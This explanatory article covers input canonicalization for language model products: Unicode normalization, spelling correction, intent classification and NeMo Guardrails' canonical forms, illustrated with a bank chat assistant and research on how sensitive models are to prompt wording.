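# Input canonicalization and prompt rewriting layers in language model products

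## What is an input canonicalization layer, and what is it for?

An input canonicalization layer converts a user's message into a standard form before a language model acts on it. Some layers only clean up the characters. Others assign the message to a category from a predefined list, or have a second language model rewrite it.

Suppose a bank's chat assistant receives three messages: "my card never came", "card still not here??" and "my card was taken". The first two customers want to know where their card is, while the third needs the bank to block a card at once. A good assistant treats the first two messages alike and the third differently, but shared wording is a poor guide to that grouping. "My card never came" has two words in common with the theft report and only one with the other delivery complaint.

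Software testers face a similar problem. A program that takes a customer's age has more possible inputs than anyone can try, so the tester divides them into groups that the designers intend the program to treat alike (negative numbers, ages 0 to 17, and ages 18 and up) and tries one or two inputs from each. This technique is called equivalence partitioning, and each group is called an equivalence class.

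This saving depends on the program treating all members of a class alike. In ordinary code, a tester can often check this by finding the line that compares the age with 18. A language model contains no such line, and nothing in its construction guarantees that it will treat "card still not here??" the same way as "my card never came". Test-based assurance is a justified claim, based mainly on test results, about how a system will behave in use. Such a claim is harder to justify for a language model because customers will send wordings that nobody tested. A canonicalization layer is meant to add an explicit step that makes the system treat equivalent wordings alike.

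The definition uses the word "intend" because the classes depend on a decision about what the system is for. The two question marks in "card still not here??" make no difference to a parcel lookup, but a bank that sends irritated customers to a human agent might want a separate class for messages punctuated that way.

### The path of a message

The raw input is the message exactly as the user sent it, including typing errors. The layer converts it into a canonical form, which is the one standard text, label or command that stands for the equivalence class. The main model, which produces the answer, image or action the user asked for, then works from the canonical form. At the bank, the layer might rewrite "card still not here??" as "My new card has not arrived." The main model reads that sentence, looks up the dispatch date and replies. The layer rewrites "My card never came" as the same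 sentence, so the main model receives the same request from both customers.

Layers come in several kinds, and products often chain them:

- A normalizer consists of fixed rules, such as whitespace cleanup or Unicode normalization, which gives a single encoding to a character that computers can store in several ways. It might cut the two question marks down to one. General rules about characters and spacing will not turn "card still not here?" into "my card never came".
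- An intent classifier assigns the message to one of a listed set of intents or commands. Both delivery complaints would get a label such as "card not arrived", and the theft report would get "card stolen".
- A rewriter uses a language model to write a new version of the message in free text.

The product also needs a fallback for when the layer fails or has low confidence. It might ask the customer a question or send the raw input through unchanged.

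Rewriting is also often used for enhancement, which adds detail to a prompt to improve the output without aiming at one standard form. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated agent that does this. It turns "fix the code" into an instruction to debug the implementation against syntax standards, and it adds QuickSort to a plain request for a function that sorts a list. The result may be better or more consistent, but two users who make the same request can get different enhanced prompts, and a user who wanted any sorting function has now asked for a specific one. A single rewriter can canonicalize and enhance in one pass, so it helps to judge canonicalization by whether different wordings of a request come out the same, and enhancement by whether the output improves.

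### The ideal layer as a function

Write x ~ y for "x and y belong to the same equivalence class". An ideal layer is a function c that takes a message and returns a message, with two properties:

1. If x ~ y, then c(x) = c(y). The function is constant on each class.
2. c(x) ~ x. The canonical form belongs to the same class as the message it replaces.

Property 1 gives both delivery complaints the same sentence, and property 2 prevents that sentence from being a report of theft. Two more properties follow, in a line each:

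- Idempotence (applying c twice changes nothing): c(x) ~ x by property 2, so c(c(x)) = c(x) by property 1.
- Separation (different classes get different forms): if c(x) = c(y), then x ~ c(x) = c(y) ~ y, so x ~ y.

Designers can easily check idempotence, without labeled data, by running the layer on its own output. If the text changes, at least one of the two properties has failed. Passing the check proves little, though, because a layer that returns every message unchanged also passes.

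The argument for separation does not work when the output is a label. "Card not arrived" is an entry in a list, not a message from a customer, so property 2 does not apply to it. Property 1 alone does not ensure separation, because a classifier that gave every message the label "card problem" would satisfy it. For labels, then, the designer has to require separation explicitly: if c(x) = c(y), then x ~ y. Someone also has to check that each label leads to the right treatment, because a classifier that always swapped the two labels would still meet both requirements, yet the bank would block the cards of customers who were waiting for them in the post.

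Real layers make errors, including false splits and false merges. In a false split, two wordings of one request get different canonical forms, which violates property 1. In a false merge, two requests that call for different treatment get the same canonical form, which violates separation. These errors are rarely equally harmful. If the bank's layer splits the delivery complaints, the two customers may get slightly different answers. If it merges the theft report with those complaints, a customer whose card was stolen gets a delivery estimate.

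What would an ideal layer buy? Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, state the aim as a condition on the model itself. They call it invariance and write it f(g(x)) = f(x), where f is the model and g is a change to the input that should leave the output as it was. Their proposal is to train models for it, by scoring groups of related answers together instead of one answer at a time. A layer gets there from outside. Suppose g only ever replaces a message with another from its own class. Then c(g(x)) = c(x) by property 1, and therefore f(c(g(x))) = f(c(x)), however touchy f may be about wording. (If f gives varying answers to a single input, the two sides have the same spread of answers instead of the same answer.)

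This guarantee covers only sameness, so if the main model handles the canonical form badly, everyone in the class gets the bad answer. The guarantee also fails if the main model can see the raw input, for instance because the product passes it along to preserve detail or keeps it in the conversation history. No real layer satisfies property 1 for every message, so the amount of uniformity a layer delivers has to be measured.

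A more basic problem is that the definition assumes every message belongs to exactly one class, but some messages fit more than one. "My card was taken" could come from someone who was robbed or from someone whose card was kept by a cash machine. The definition also assumes that if x ~ y and y ~ z, then x ~ z, but small differences in meaning add up. Take this series of messages: "my card never came", "my card went missing in the post", "my card went missing", "my card is gone", "my card was taken". Many people would accept each neighbouring pair as roughly the same request, yet the first and last need different handling. The designers have to split the series somewhere, and wherever they do, two very similar messages end up in different classes.

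### How sensitive current models are to wording

If the main model already responded the same way to every wording of a request, the bank would have much less use for a canonicalization layer, though it might still want labels for its other software. The case for a layer therefore depends heavily on how much wording affects the models in current products.

Prompt wording certainly affected older models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence, including an evaluation of 20 models on 39 tasks, with over 6.5 million instances, in which paraphrasing the prompts changed both the models' scores and their ranking. For Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from 2023, the gap between the best and worst prompts reached 45 points.

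In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) had models classify each text under 30 rephrasings of the instruction and averaged the predictions for each text into a distribution p over the C possible labels. They defined sensitivity as the normalized entropy of that distribution, −Σ p(y) ln p(y) / ln C. It is 0 if every rephrasing yields the same label with certainty and 1 if the predictions spread evenly over all the labels. Sensitivity can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. It is also calculated separately for each text, so opposite changes on different texts cannot cancel out, as they can in the averages that several newer studies compare.

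The largest of the recent studies, by Xie and colleagues, dates from August 2026. They took 12,000 instructions covering code, mathematics, creative writing and other tasks, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each. Alibaba's Qwen-plus answered each of the resulting 132,000 prompts once, and a third model, Grok 4 Fast, scored the answers from 1 to 100. The standard deviation of the scores ranged across six task domains from 8.7 points for health questions to 14.2 for logic puzzles. Instructions with higher average scores showed less spread. Xie and colleagues call this relation a scaling law, but some of it must come from the scoring scale, because scores that average 95 out of 100 have little room to vary.

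Those figures probably overstate the effect of wording alone. Only two of the ten variants were plain paraphrases. The rest changed the style, added typing errors, buried the task in irrelevant text or made it vaguer, and a vaguer instruction is arguably a different request. The judge compared every answer with the original instruction and was told to give different scores for even subtle differences in quality, which builds in some spread. No one sent the same prompt eleven times to measure how much the scores vary when the wording stays fixed.

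In an October 2026 study with tighter controls, *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues found the opposite. They asked models whether to attend first to a person or animal in little danger or to an object about to be damaged. In one scene, rain is falling on a dog in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour. To check that their results did not depend on phrasing, they had a model rewrite all 285 questions and had two other models vet the rewrites for equivalence, constraints, natural English and a real change of wording. They dropped any item that either model rejected, which left 262 matched prompts. Four models answered each version four times. The table gives the share of answers that put the person or animal first.

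| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.69% | 11.74% | −2.96 (−6.30 to +0.28) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.37% | 19.47% | +2.10 (−4.82 to +9.06) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.70% | 15.65% | −1.05 (−5.64 to +3.78) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.63% | 73.00% | −5.63 (−22.27 to +9.78) |

All four intervals include zero, as do the four for a second measure, the share of prompts with at least one such answer. Li and colleagues conclude that they detect no statistically reliable shift, but add that arbitrary rewording might still have an effect. That caution is justified, because Jev's interval includes a drop of 22 points and an average can stay stable even when many individual answers reverse. The rewrites were also careful, complete sentences that kept the two options in their original order, which makes them a milder test than a message like "Card still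 not here??"

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, offers stronger evidence of stability because he tested for equivalence instead of just failing to find a difference. Eight reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, took 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three sets of instructions: a bare question, an expert persona with a prescribed method, and a request for a single-letter reply. No model's scores differed significantly across the three. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. Scores were equivalent within two points in all nine pairwise comparisons for both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, but in none of the nine for two small models that scored around 60%. The questions never changed, however, and they were easy for the strongest models, whose scores might vary more on harder questions. *ReasonIF* (2025) reports a similar result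 from a small check with two prompts and three reasoning models.

Research on agents, systems where a model uses tools over several steps, is less reassuring and closer to the bank's situation. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with five paraphrases of every task. One of their two benchmarks simulates customer service, including refunds and cancellations, though only 26 of its tasks had reliable answer keys. The ratio of accuracy on the paraphrases to accuracy on the originals still varied substantially between models, and the newest models generally showed modest improvements. For most of the models, reworded instructions hurt performance more than broken tools did.

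Models that grade other models' work also remain sensitive to wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that verdicts agreed poorly across paraphrased grading instructions, although an automatic measure put the paraphrases' average similarity in meaning at 0.93. When human annotators rated whether pairs of those instructions required the same evaluation task, the average was 76 out of 100. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect real differences in meaning, which was also the difficulty with the chain of card messages.

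The evidence loosely suggests that strong models are steady on self-contained questions with one right answer, and less steady when they must act over several steps or make a judgement, but the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this. A bank would have to measure its own assistant, separating the variation caused by rewording from the variation between repeated runs of an identical input. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which observes that "users do not speak in canonical templates", treats robustness to rewording and consistency over repeated runs as separate dimensions of reliability.

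A model's answers to identical text can vary a lot. In the main experiment by Li and colleagues, with thinking off or at its lowest setting, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3 Flash and Kimi K3 each gave conflicting choices on more than a third of the prompts when they answered the same text four times. At the highest thinking settings, the share fell to between 10% and 18%. No canonicalization layer can remove that variation, because the main model already receives identical input. The bank should send "my card never came" twenty times before it sends twenty paraphrases, and count only the extra disagreement among the paraphrases as something a layer could remove.

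## What can fixed rules normalize, and what meaning can they destroy?

The normalizer is the simplest of these layers. Suppose one of the bank's customers switches between an English and a Ukrainian keyboard, where the Cyrillic letter с shares a key with the Latin c, and types a message into a web form that replaces apostrophes with a code. The table shows how the message changes as it passes through a normalizer with every common step switched on.

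| Step | Text after the step | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | `Zoë Smyth&#39;s сard never arived. Is the US rate still 4½%?` | |
| Decoding | `Zoë Smyth's сard never arived. Is the US rate still 4½%?` | The web code became an apostrophe |
| Unicode normalization, NFC | `Zoë Smyth's сard never arived. Is the US rate still 4½%?` | The ë, sent as an e plus separate dots, became one character |
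| Unicode normalization, NFKC | `Zoë Smyth's сard never arived. Is the US rate still 41⁄2%?` | The ½ became three characters |
| Look-alike and invisible characters | `Zoë Smyth's card never arived. Is the US rate still 41⁄2%?` | The Cyrillic с in "card" became a Latin c, and an invisible soft hyphen in "never" disappeared |
| Whitespace | `Zoë Smyth's card never arived. Is the US rate still 41⁄2%?` | Two spaces between the sentences became one |
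| Case | `zoë smyth's card never arived. is the us rate still 41⁄2%?` | All capitals became small letters |
| Spelling correction | `zoë smith's card never arrived. is the us rate still 41⁄2%?` | "arived" became "arrived", and "smyth" became "smith" |

The early steps did no harm, but in the final text the card belongs to someone other than the customer, the country's name reads as a pronoun, and the interest rate reads as 41 halves, or 20.5%.

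### From characters to capitals

Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, allows several encodings of some characters. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences represent the same abstract character and should always look and behave the same, like the two encodings of ë. Compatibility equivalence is weaker, because the appearance or behavior may differ, as it does between ½ and 1/2. The normalization form NFC merges only canonical equivalents, while NFKC merges both kinds.

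NFC and NFKC both first break each character into its parts, repeatedly if those parts have parts. They then sort the accents and other marks into a fixed order and recombine what they can. A letter d with one dot above and one below comes out the same whichever dot the user typed first. NFKC differs only in the first stage, where it also breaks up characters such as ligatures, superscripts and fractions.

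NFC is safe for almost any message because canonical equivalents should look identical. It also does little, and leaves plain English text in ASCII unchanged. NFKC is riskier. For example, it turns 2⁵, which equals 32, into 25. The Unicode Consortium warns that it "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text" and compares it to lowercasing, which helps identify core meaning but is not always appropriate. The bank could reasonably use NFKC on an account reference field, which should contain no fractions or exponents, and NFC on the message itself.

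Some invisible characters carry meaning. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with an invisible non-joiner between two of its characters and "names of" without it. For account names, website names and similar identifiers, the standard suggests that systems that want natural spelling should allow such characters only in contexts that need them. A normalizer for free text could do the same instead of deleting every invisible character.

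For look-alikes, the same standard defines a "skeleton", which replaces each character with a representative of all the characters that resemble it. Two strings are confusable if their skeletons match. Under the standard, skeletons are intended for comparison, not display. The digit 1 becomes a small letter l, so a main model given skeletons would get the customer's account number with letters in it. The table's normalizer only replaced one Cyrillic letter inside an otherwise Latin word. Even that narrower rule needs care when a message quotes Ukrainian.

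Whitespace cleanup is usually harmless in a sentence but harmful in anything with a layout. A pasted bank statement loses its columns, and a Python program can stop working because its indentation is part of the code. Lower-casing merges "US" with "us" and "May" with "may". It can also mislead a later spelling corrector by removing clues such as the capital in "Smyth", which suggests that the word is a name.

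### What the rules guarantee

A fixed rule always gives the same output for the same input, which a language model often does not. NFC also guarantees that canonically equivalent strings have identical NFC forms, and that each form is equivalent to the string it replaces. These are the two properties of the ideal layer, so idempotence and separation follow as before. NFC can meet this standard because Unicode defines exactly which strings are equivalent, whereas nobody has such a definition for requests about bank cards.

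Developers can check the code as well as the specification. The Unicode Consortium publishes a test file whose results every conforming implementation must reproduce. Because Unicode has a finite list of characters, a developer can also run a rule on each one. A rule set can also be kept fixed across software updates. Under a policy in force since version 4.1, a string normalizes to the same result in every version of Unicode that contains all its characters. If a future version added a single character for Q with a caron, NFC would still leave the existing two-character sequence unchanged.

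Fixed rules do not bring these benefits automatically. The look-alike data change between versions, so anyone who stores skeletons has to recompute them after an update. In versions before 7.0, applying the mapping twice sometimes gave a different result from applying it once, because of errors in producing the data.

Chaining steps can also break the guarantees that each step provides. Joining two normalized strings, such as a prompt template and the customer's message, may produce a string that is not normalized, because an accent at the start of the second can attach to a letter at the end of the first. Deleting an invisible character between a letter and an accent has the same effect. The skeleton procedure therefore normalizes at the start and again at the end, and a normalizer that deletes characters should do the same.

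### Why checks come after normalization

Products often check a message before the main model reads it, for example for its length or for content that the bank does not want to process. It matters whether these checks run before or after canonicalization. MITRE's *Incorrect Behavior Order*, entry CWE-180 in a public catalog of software weaknesses, describes a product that validates its input before canonicalizing it and so fails to detect data that canonicalization makes invalid.

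A length limit shows the problem in a harmless form. If the bank allows 500 characters and counts them before NFKC, a 500-character message containing one ½ will pass the check and reach the main model with 502. Likewise, if a content check runs on the raw input, passing it doesn't show that the normalized text the main model receives would also pass. The check should therefore run after the last step that changes the text, including any rewriter that follows the normalizer. If the product also shows the main model the raw input, it has to check both versions.

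GCVE's *Incorrect Behavior Order*, a copy of the entry in another vulnerability database, recommends decoding and canonicalizing input before validating it, and not decoding the same input twice. The last part is easy to overlook because running NFC twice does no harm, but decoding twice can change the meaning. If a customer asks how to write the code `&#39;` on a web page, the code may arrive as `&amp;#39;`. Decoding it once restores what the customer typed. Decoding it again produces an apostrophe, and the question no longer makes sense. Designers should therefore decode once on arrival and apply the idempotence check only to the steps that follow.

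### Spelling has no agreed standard form

Spelling correctors, unlike the character rules, have no published standard to aim at. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, report that many industrial systems run a corrector first so that the core system can work with clean text, and they argue that this does not solve the problem. There is no agreement on what counts as a misspelling or on when a text is normalized. "Labor" and "labour" are both correct, and neither is the standard form of the other. Some unusual spellings are deliberate. A writer who stretches "wow" over a dozen letters is adding emphasis, which matters to a bank that wants to notice when customers are upset.

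Many of the words missing from a corrector's dictionary are names. A common method is to replace a missing word with the nearest known one, measured by how many letters must be added, removed or changed. If the dictionary in a pharmacy's assistant lacks the antibiotic cycloserine, the corrector could change it to cyclosporine, a drug two edits away that suppresses the immune system. Adding drug names and customers' surnames to the dictionary prevents that error, but it also gives the corrector more wrong words to choose from. Once "Smyth" is in the dictionary, for example, the corrector can change a mistyped "Smith" to "Smyth".

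Another approach is to treat similar words as one instead of trying to find the right word. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to guarantee robustness to misspellings this way. It groups words into clusters according to the misspellings they could share, then replaces each word in a sentence, misspelled or not, with its cluster's code. A model that receives only the codes must give the same prediction for every misspelling that leaves them unchanged. If a sentence's possible misspellings produce several sequences of codes, there are often few enough to try them all.

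The method needs stability, meaning that misspellings of a sentence lead to few different codes, and fidelity, meaning that the codes keep enough information for the task. These goals conflict. "Card" and "cart" can both lose a letter and become "car", so perfect stability requires them to share a code. "Cart" and "part" can both become "art", and "part" and "past" can both become "pat". "Card" and "past" therefore end up with the same code, and a bank can't tell from the code which word a message contained. Smaller clusters keep more meaning, but then some misspellings change the code. Unicode's look-alike data involve a similar compromise. If X resembles Y and Y resembles Z, the rules treat X and Z as confusable too, and the Unicode Consortium accepts that the test will sometimes include too much.

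Jones and colleagues paired their codes with BERT, a Google language model from 2018, on six English language understanding tasks. Average accuracy was 71.3% when they counted an answer as correct only if it stayed correct under every misspelling in the family they considered. An earlier defense based on a typo corrector reached 35.3% against a simple search for harmful misspellings. Both figures describe the worst case, which is relevant for a guarantee but is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary customers' typos.

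### How well newer models cope with typing errors

Spelling correction is worth its risks only if the main model handles misspelled messages badly, and language models can already handle many misspellings themselves. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) tested models on naming a word from its definition, using only definitions that each model had answered correctly without typos. After one random character was inserted into an important word, the 2024 model Gemma 2 still answered 86% correctly with 2 billion parameters, 93% with 9 billion and 95% with 27 billion.

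Tsuji and colleagues then found the neurons that responded most strongly to errors and switched off the top 0.5%. In the smallest model, this reduced accuracy from 86% to 73% on misspelled definitions, and also from 100% to 84% on clean ones. Switching off randomly chosen neurons had little effect. The model apparently corrects errors with some of the same neurons it uses to process clean text, which lets it use the context of the whole sentence, unlike a corrector that compares single words with a dictionary.

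Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models of 1 to 13 billion parameters in 12 languages. They used each language's keyboard layout to generate typos, such as hitting a neighboring key or swapping two letters. With one error per ten words, the largest instruction-tuned models in the three families lost 3.7%, 4.3% and 5.7% of their average score. The smallest lost 9.9%, 9.5% and 5.7%, so size helped in two families and made no difference in the third, Qwen.

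The averages hide large differences between languages. Gemma's English score rose by 2%, while its Russian score fell by 11.9% and its Bengali score by 10.6%. Qwen's Bengali score fell by 17.5%. The effect also varied by task. Qwen could judge whether one sentence follows from another almost as well as before, but scores on mathematical problems fell across the model families, particularly at higher error rates.

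The kind of error matters too. On mathematical problems in four languages, one Gemma model scored 53.8 with the keyboard-based errors and 46.9 with the same number of errors placed without regard to the keyboard. Random insertions, like those in the word-definition test, may therefore overstate the harm of real typos. Zhao and colleagues left all numbers intact, though, so their test doesn't cover errors such as a bank customer mistyping an amount.

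People commonly type Japanese words in Roman letters, which software converts into Japanese characters, so one wrong key can produce an entirely different string. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) tested eleven models of up to 20 billion parameters on 384 multiple-choice questions, introducing five kinds of error.

| Version of the question | Average accuracy |
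|---|---|
| Original | 60.9% |
| Two keys swapped before conversion | 56.2% |
| One wrong key before conversion | 54.2% |
| Wrong word with the same pronunciation | 60.5% |
| English word typed in Japanese mode | 60.9% |
| Full-width letters and digits | 61.0% |

NFKC would perfectly convert full-width characters back to ordinary ones, but this would not improve accuracy, because the models already read both equally well. The errors that do reduce accuracy are much harder to repair with rules. When "sanka" (participation) becomes "sanak", the conversion produces two unrelated characters and a stray k, and a dictionary of Japanese words offers no obvious way to recover the original. The larger models were no more robust to such errors. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, fell from 70.8% to 61.5% with a wrong key. Results for single models are noisy, though. One variant of GPT-OSS gained 3.7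 points with full-width characters, which are very unlikely to have made the questions easier.

None of these three studies tested a flagship model, and all report accuracy, which does not show how often an error changed an individual answer. They suggest that correcting English input helps little when the main model is large. Suppose one message in five contains a typing error and the bank's model fails on 4% of those because of it. Perfect correction would prevent failures on 0.8% of all messages, so a corrector that spoils more than one message in 125, for instance by changing a surname, does more harm than good. The same calculation could favor correction if the model is small, or if customers write in Bengali and the corrector works well in that language.

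## How does a system reduce a message to a listed intent or command?

An intent classifier replaces the customer's message with a label such as "card not arrived", whereas character cleanup and spelling correction keep the customer's wording. Companies built assistants this way before large language models existed. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual design, which tools such as Rasa and Google's Dialogflow followed. One component extracts the intent from the message, along with details such as dates or amounts, and a second picks the next step in the conversation. A designer lists every intent, conversation state and reply in advance. This gives tight control, but the assistants are rigid and take a lot of work to build and update.

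In Dialogflow CX, as Google Cloud explains, the designer writes at least 10 to 20 example messages for each intent and marks the parts that vary. In "What is the forecast tomorrow for Tokyo?", the designer marks "tomorrow" as the date and "Tokyo" as the place. When a user later asks about Friday in Sydney, the classifier recognizes the intent and extracts the new values. It gives confidence scores from 0 to 1 only to intents that the designer has made available at that point in the conversation. The classifier returns the highest-scoring intent if its score reaches a threshold. Otherwise, it reports no match.

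The canonical form has to include the extracted values as well as the intent label, as in "spending, month = March". "How much did I spend in March?" and "How much did I spend in April?" have the same intent, so a bank that kept only the label could not tell which month the customer meant.

### One message's path through NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's open-source toolkit for controlling assistants built on language models. Instead of training a classifier, it has a language model write the label, which it calls a canonical form. NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts* defines this as "a paraphrase of the utterance to a standard, usually shorter, form". Developers write their definitions in a small language called Colang. The bank's might include these:

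```
define user report stolen card
  "my card was taken"
  "someone stole my bank card"
  "a thief has my card"

define flow stolen card
  user report stolen card
  execute block_card
  bot confirm card blocked
```

The first block lists example messages for one canonical form. The second is a flow, which sets out what happens when a message receives that form.

NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide* traces the user message "how many unemployed people were there in March?" through an assistant that answers questions about the US jobs report.

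1. **Search.** The toolkit converts the message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then finds the five nearest of the developer's example messages. Three of them have the form "ask about headline numbers" and two have "ask about household survey data".
2. **Canonical form.** The toolkit builds a prompt from general instructions, a sample conversation, the five examples and the current conversation. A language model responds with "ask about headline numbers".
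3. **Next step.** If a flow matches that form, the flow decides what happens next. Here none does, so the toolkit searches for the most similar flows, puts up to five in a second prompt, and gets back "response about headline numbers".
4. **Reply.** The toolkit retrieves relevant passages from the jobs report, and a third model call writes that 8.4 million people were unemployed in March 2021.

The other form would also have been defensible in the second step. One of the two "household survey" examples is also a question about how many people were unemployed, though only the long-term unemployed, and the US government counts unemployed people through its household survey. A better model would not resolve this ambiguity, because the developer's two classes overlap.

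The search for examples deserves as much attention as the model that writes the canonical form. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) describes the toolkit's effectiveness as closely tied to this search. Two wordings of a request can retrieve different examples, which then go into the model's prompt. Wording can therefore affect the canonical form through the examples as well as through the message itself, even though the layer is meant to remove that effect.

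The prompt also contains the conversation so far, which the model needs to interpret a message like "tell me more". The same message can therefore get different forms in different conversations, whereas the ideal layer would always give it the same form. Testing a message on its own doesn't show which form it will get in the middle of a conversation.

### Whether the raw input still reaches the main model

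In NeMo Guardrails, the path a message takes determines whether the main model also receives the raw input. If it receives the raw input, uniform treatment is no longer guaranteed.

In one of NVIDIA's examples, a user writes "Hello!" and a single model call produces the form "express greeting". A flow matches, and the developer has already written the replies. The user's wording can affect the outcome only through the form, so "Hi" and "Wassup?" get the same treatment if they get the same form. (A developer can supply several versions of a reply, and the toolkit then picks one at random.)

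The user next asks for the capital of France. The system reduces this to the canonical form "ask general question", which matches no flow. After two more model calls, the assistant answers Paris. The canonical form includes neither France nor capitals, so a later stage must have received the user's own words.

The conversation history can carry intents into the final prompt. NVIDIA's *Prompt Customization* describes a history variable that developers can include in a prompt, and a filter that removes message text from it, leaving only the intents and actions. If a developer applied that filter to the final prompt, it would show the main model that the user had asked a general question but not which one. At the bank, the filtered prompt would show that a customer had asked about spending but omit the month. To withhold the raw input without losing such details, the developer would have to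 extract them as separate values, as in the older design.

When the main model writes the reply, the canonical form guides it but doesn't replace the message, so rewording the message can still change the answer. In the setup Rebedea and colleagues describe, even identical messages can get different replies because of the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's output is. They set it to 0 for the canonical form and the next step, but to 0.7 or 1 for the reply.

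The extra calls take more time and money. Rebedea and colleagues put both at about three times what a single call without the toolkit takes, because each stage has to wait for the one before. In NVIDIA's examples, the greeting took 0.48 seconds and the question about France took 1.79 seconds. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* describes two shortcuts. A single call can produce the form, the next step and the reply together, or the toolkit can choose the form from embeddings alone, without calling a language model for that stage.

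### Open-ended forms and closed lists

A conventional classifier can only return a label from its list. In NeMo Guardrails, the developer's forms serve as examples, and the model may write a new one. Rebedea and colleagues describe a travel assistant with a flow for booking bus tickets. If a customer wants to book a flight, the model can write a suitable form and then generate a similar series of steps. A classifier without a flight intent on its list would have to reject the request or give it a different label.

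That freedom can also prevent a rule from taking effect. Suppose the bank's model labels a message "report card theft" instead of "report stolen card". The label has the right meaning, but its text does not match the flow, so the card-blocking step does not run and the system has to make another model call to decide what to do. This false split is much more serious than one that gives two delivery complaints slightly different answers.

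Similarity matching is meant to repair such splits. The toolkit compares the embedding of the model's form with those of the listed forms and accepts a listed form that is similar enough, even if the wording differs. If the similarity threshold is too high, "report card theft" will still fail to match "report stolen card". If it is too low, "report lost card" may also match "report stolen card", and a customer who only wanted help finding a card will have it blocked.

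In 2023, Rebedea and colleagues tested both kinds of matching on 231 messages from a public banking dataset, three for each of 77 intents. The table shows the share of messages that received the right intent when the toolkit could search all the available examples. Similarity matching used a threshold of 0.6.

| Model | Exact matching | Similarity matching |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
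| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.76 | not reported |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Dolly v2 3B | 0.32 | 0.62 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a newer OpenAI model than text-davinci-003, did far worse with exact matching because it wrote a wider variety of forms. Similarity matching recovered 35 of the 62 percentage points it had lost, so more than half of its apparent errors were acceptable forms worded differently than expected. The layer was supposed to remove variation in wording from customers' messages, but its own output varied in the same way.

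Similarity matching helped less on a second dataset of 226 small-talk messages across 76 intents. It raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score only from 0.44 to 0.56 and left text-davinci-003's at 0.89. The same threshold may not work for every list of intents.

The number of examples made a large difference. With exact matching on the banking messages, text-davinci-003's score fell from 0.77 to 0.65 when the toolkit had three examples of each intent to search, and to 0.50 when it had one. This is probably because a single example covers only one way of making a request, so the search may miss it when a customer words the request differently. Rebedea and colleagues recommend at least three examples per intent.

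A wrong form did not always lead to a wrong next step. With one example per intent, text-davinci-003 chose the right step for 63% of the banking messages but identified the right intent for only 50%. The accuracy of the step may matter more to the bank, since a mislabeled message does no harm if the customer still gets the right treatment.

With only 231 messages, small differences in the table mean little. The gap between text-davinci-003 and Llama 2 with exact matching is about two messages. The test also weighted every intent equally, whereas a real bank may get hundreds of questions about late cards for each one about an obscure fee.

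These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models date from 2022 and 2023, though NVIDIA was still presenting the same evaluation as preliminary results in September 2026. Current models are probably better at keeping to a list when told to, and the prompt in NVIDIA's greeting example now includes an instruction to choose from one. Many model providers also let developers restrict the output to a fixed set of strings. This prevents invented forms, but the model can still choose the wrong string, and the developer has to decide what it should return when none fits.

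### Messages that fit no listed intent

All 231 banking messages belonged to one of the 77 intents, so being unable to answer "none of these" did not lower a system's score. Real customers also ask about things the designers did not plan for, and some write to the wrong company. Recognizing such messages is called out-of-scope detection.

The simplest method sets a threshold for how closely a message must match the best intent. Dialogflow applies one to its confidence score, and NeMo Guardrails can do something similar when it uses embeddings alone. According to NVIDIA, a message that falls below the threshold gets the developer's fallback intent, if there is one, and otherwise goes to the language model. This threshold applies to the customer's message, unlike the one in the 2023 evaluation, which applied to the form the model had already written.

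A threshold works only when messages within scope score higher than messages outside it, and sometimes they don't. Suppose "still no sign of the plastic" scores 0.52 for "card not arrived", while "when will my birthday card arrive?" scores 0.58. Any threshold that accepts the first message also accepts the second. The designer can add the first message as an example of its intent, but other customers will phrase the question in other unusual ways.

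Designers can also give the classifier examples of what to reject. Google Cloud describes a room-booking assistant with the example phrase "I'd like to book a room." A customer might write "I'd like to buy a book about rooms", which shares several words with that phrase. The designer can put the customer's sentence in a "default negative intent", a built-in category for messages that should match none of the others.

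Negative examples apply to every intent, however. If a designer adds "international calling" to keep such messages away from an international travel intent, the phrase will no longer match an international calling intent either. The examples can also become outdated when a request that was once out of scope gets its own intent. Google Cloud recommends reviewing them regularly and avoiding very large numbers of them, because adding 10,000, for example, would harm the matching of normal intents.

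A language model can instead receive a description of each intent and the option to answer "none of these". It can then use the meaning of the whole message, which should help with the book about rooms. But each description has to state what the intent covers and what it excludes. If the bank describes an intent only as "questions about cards", a question about business cards would fit the description.

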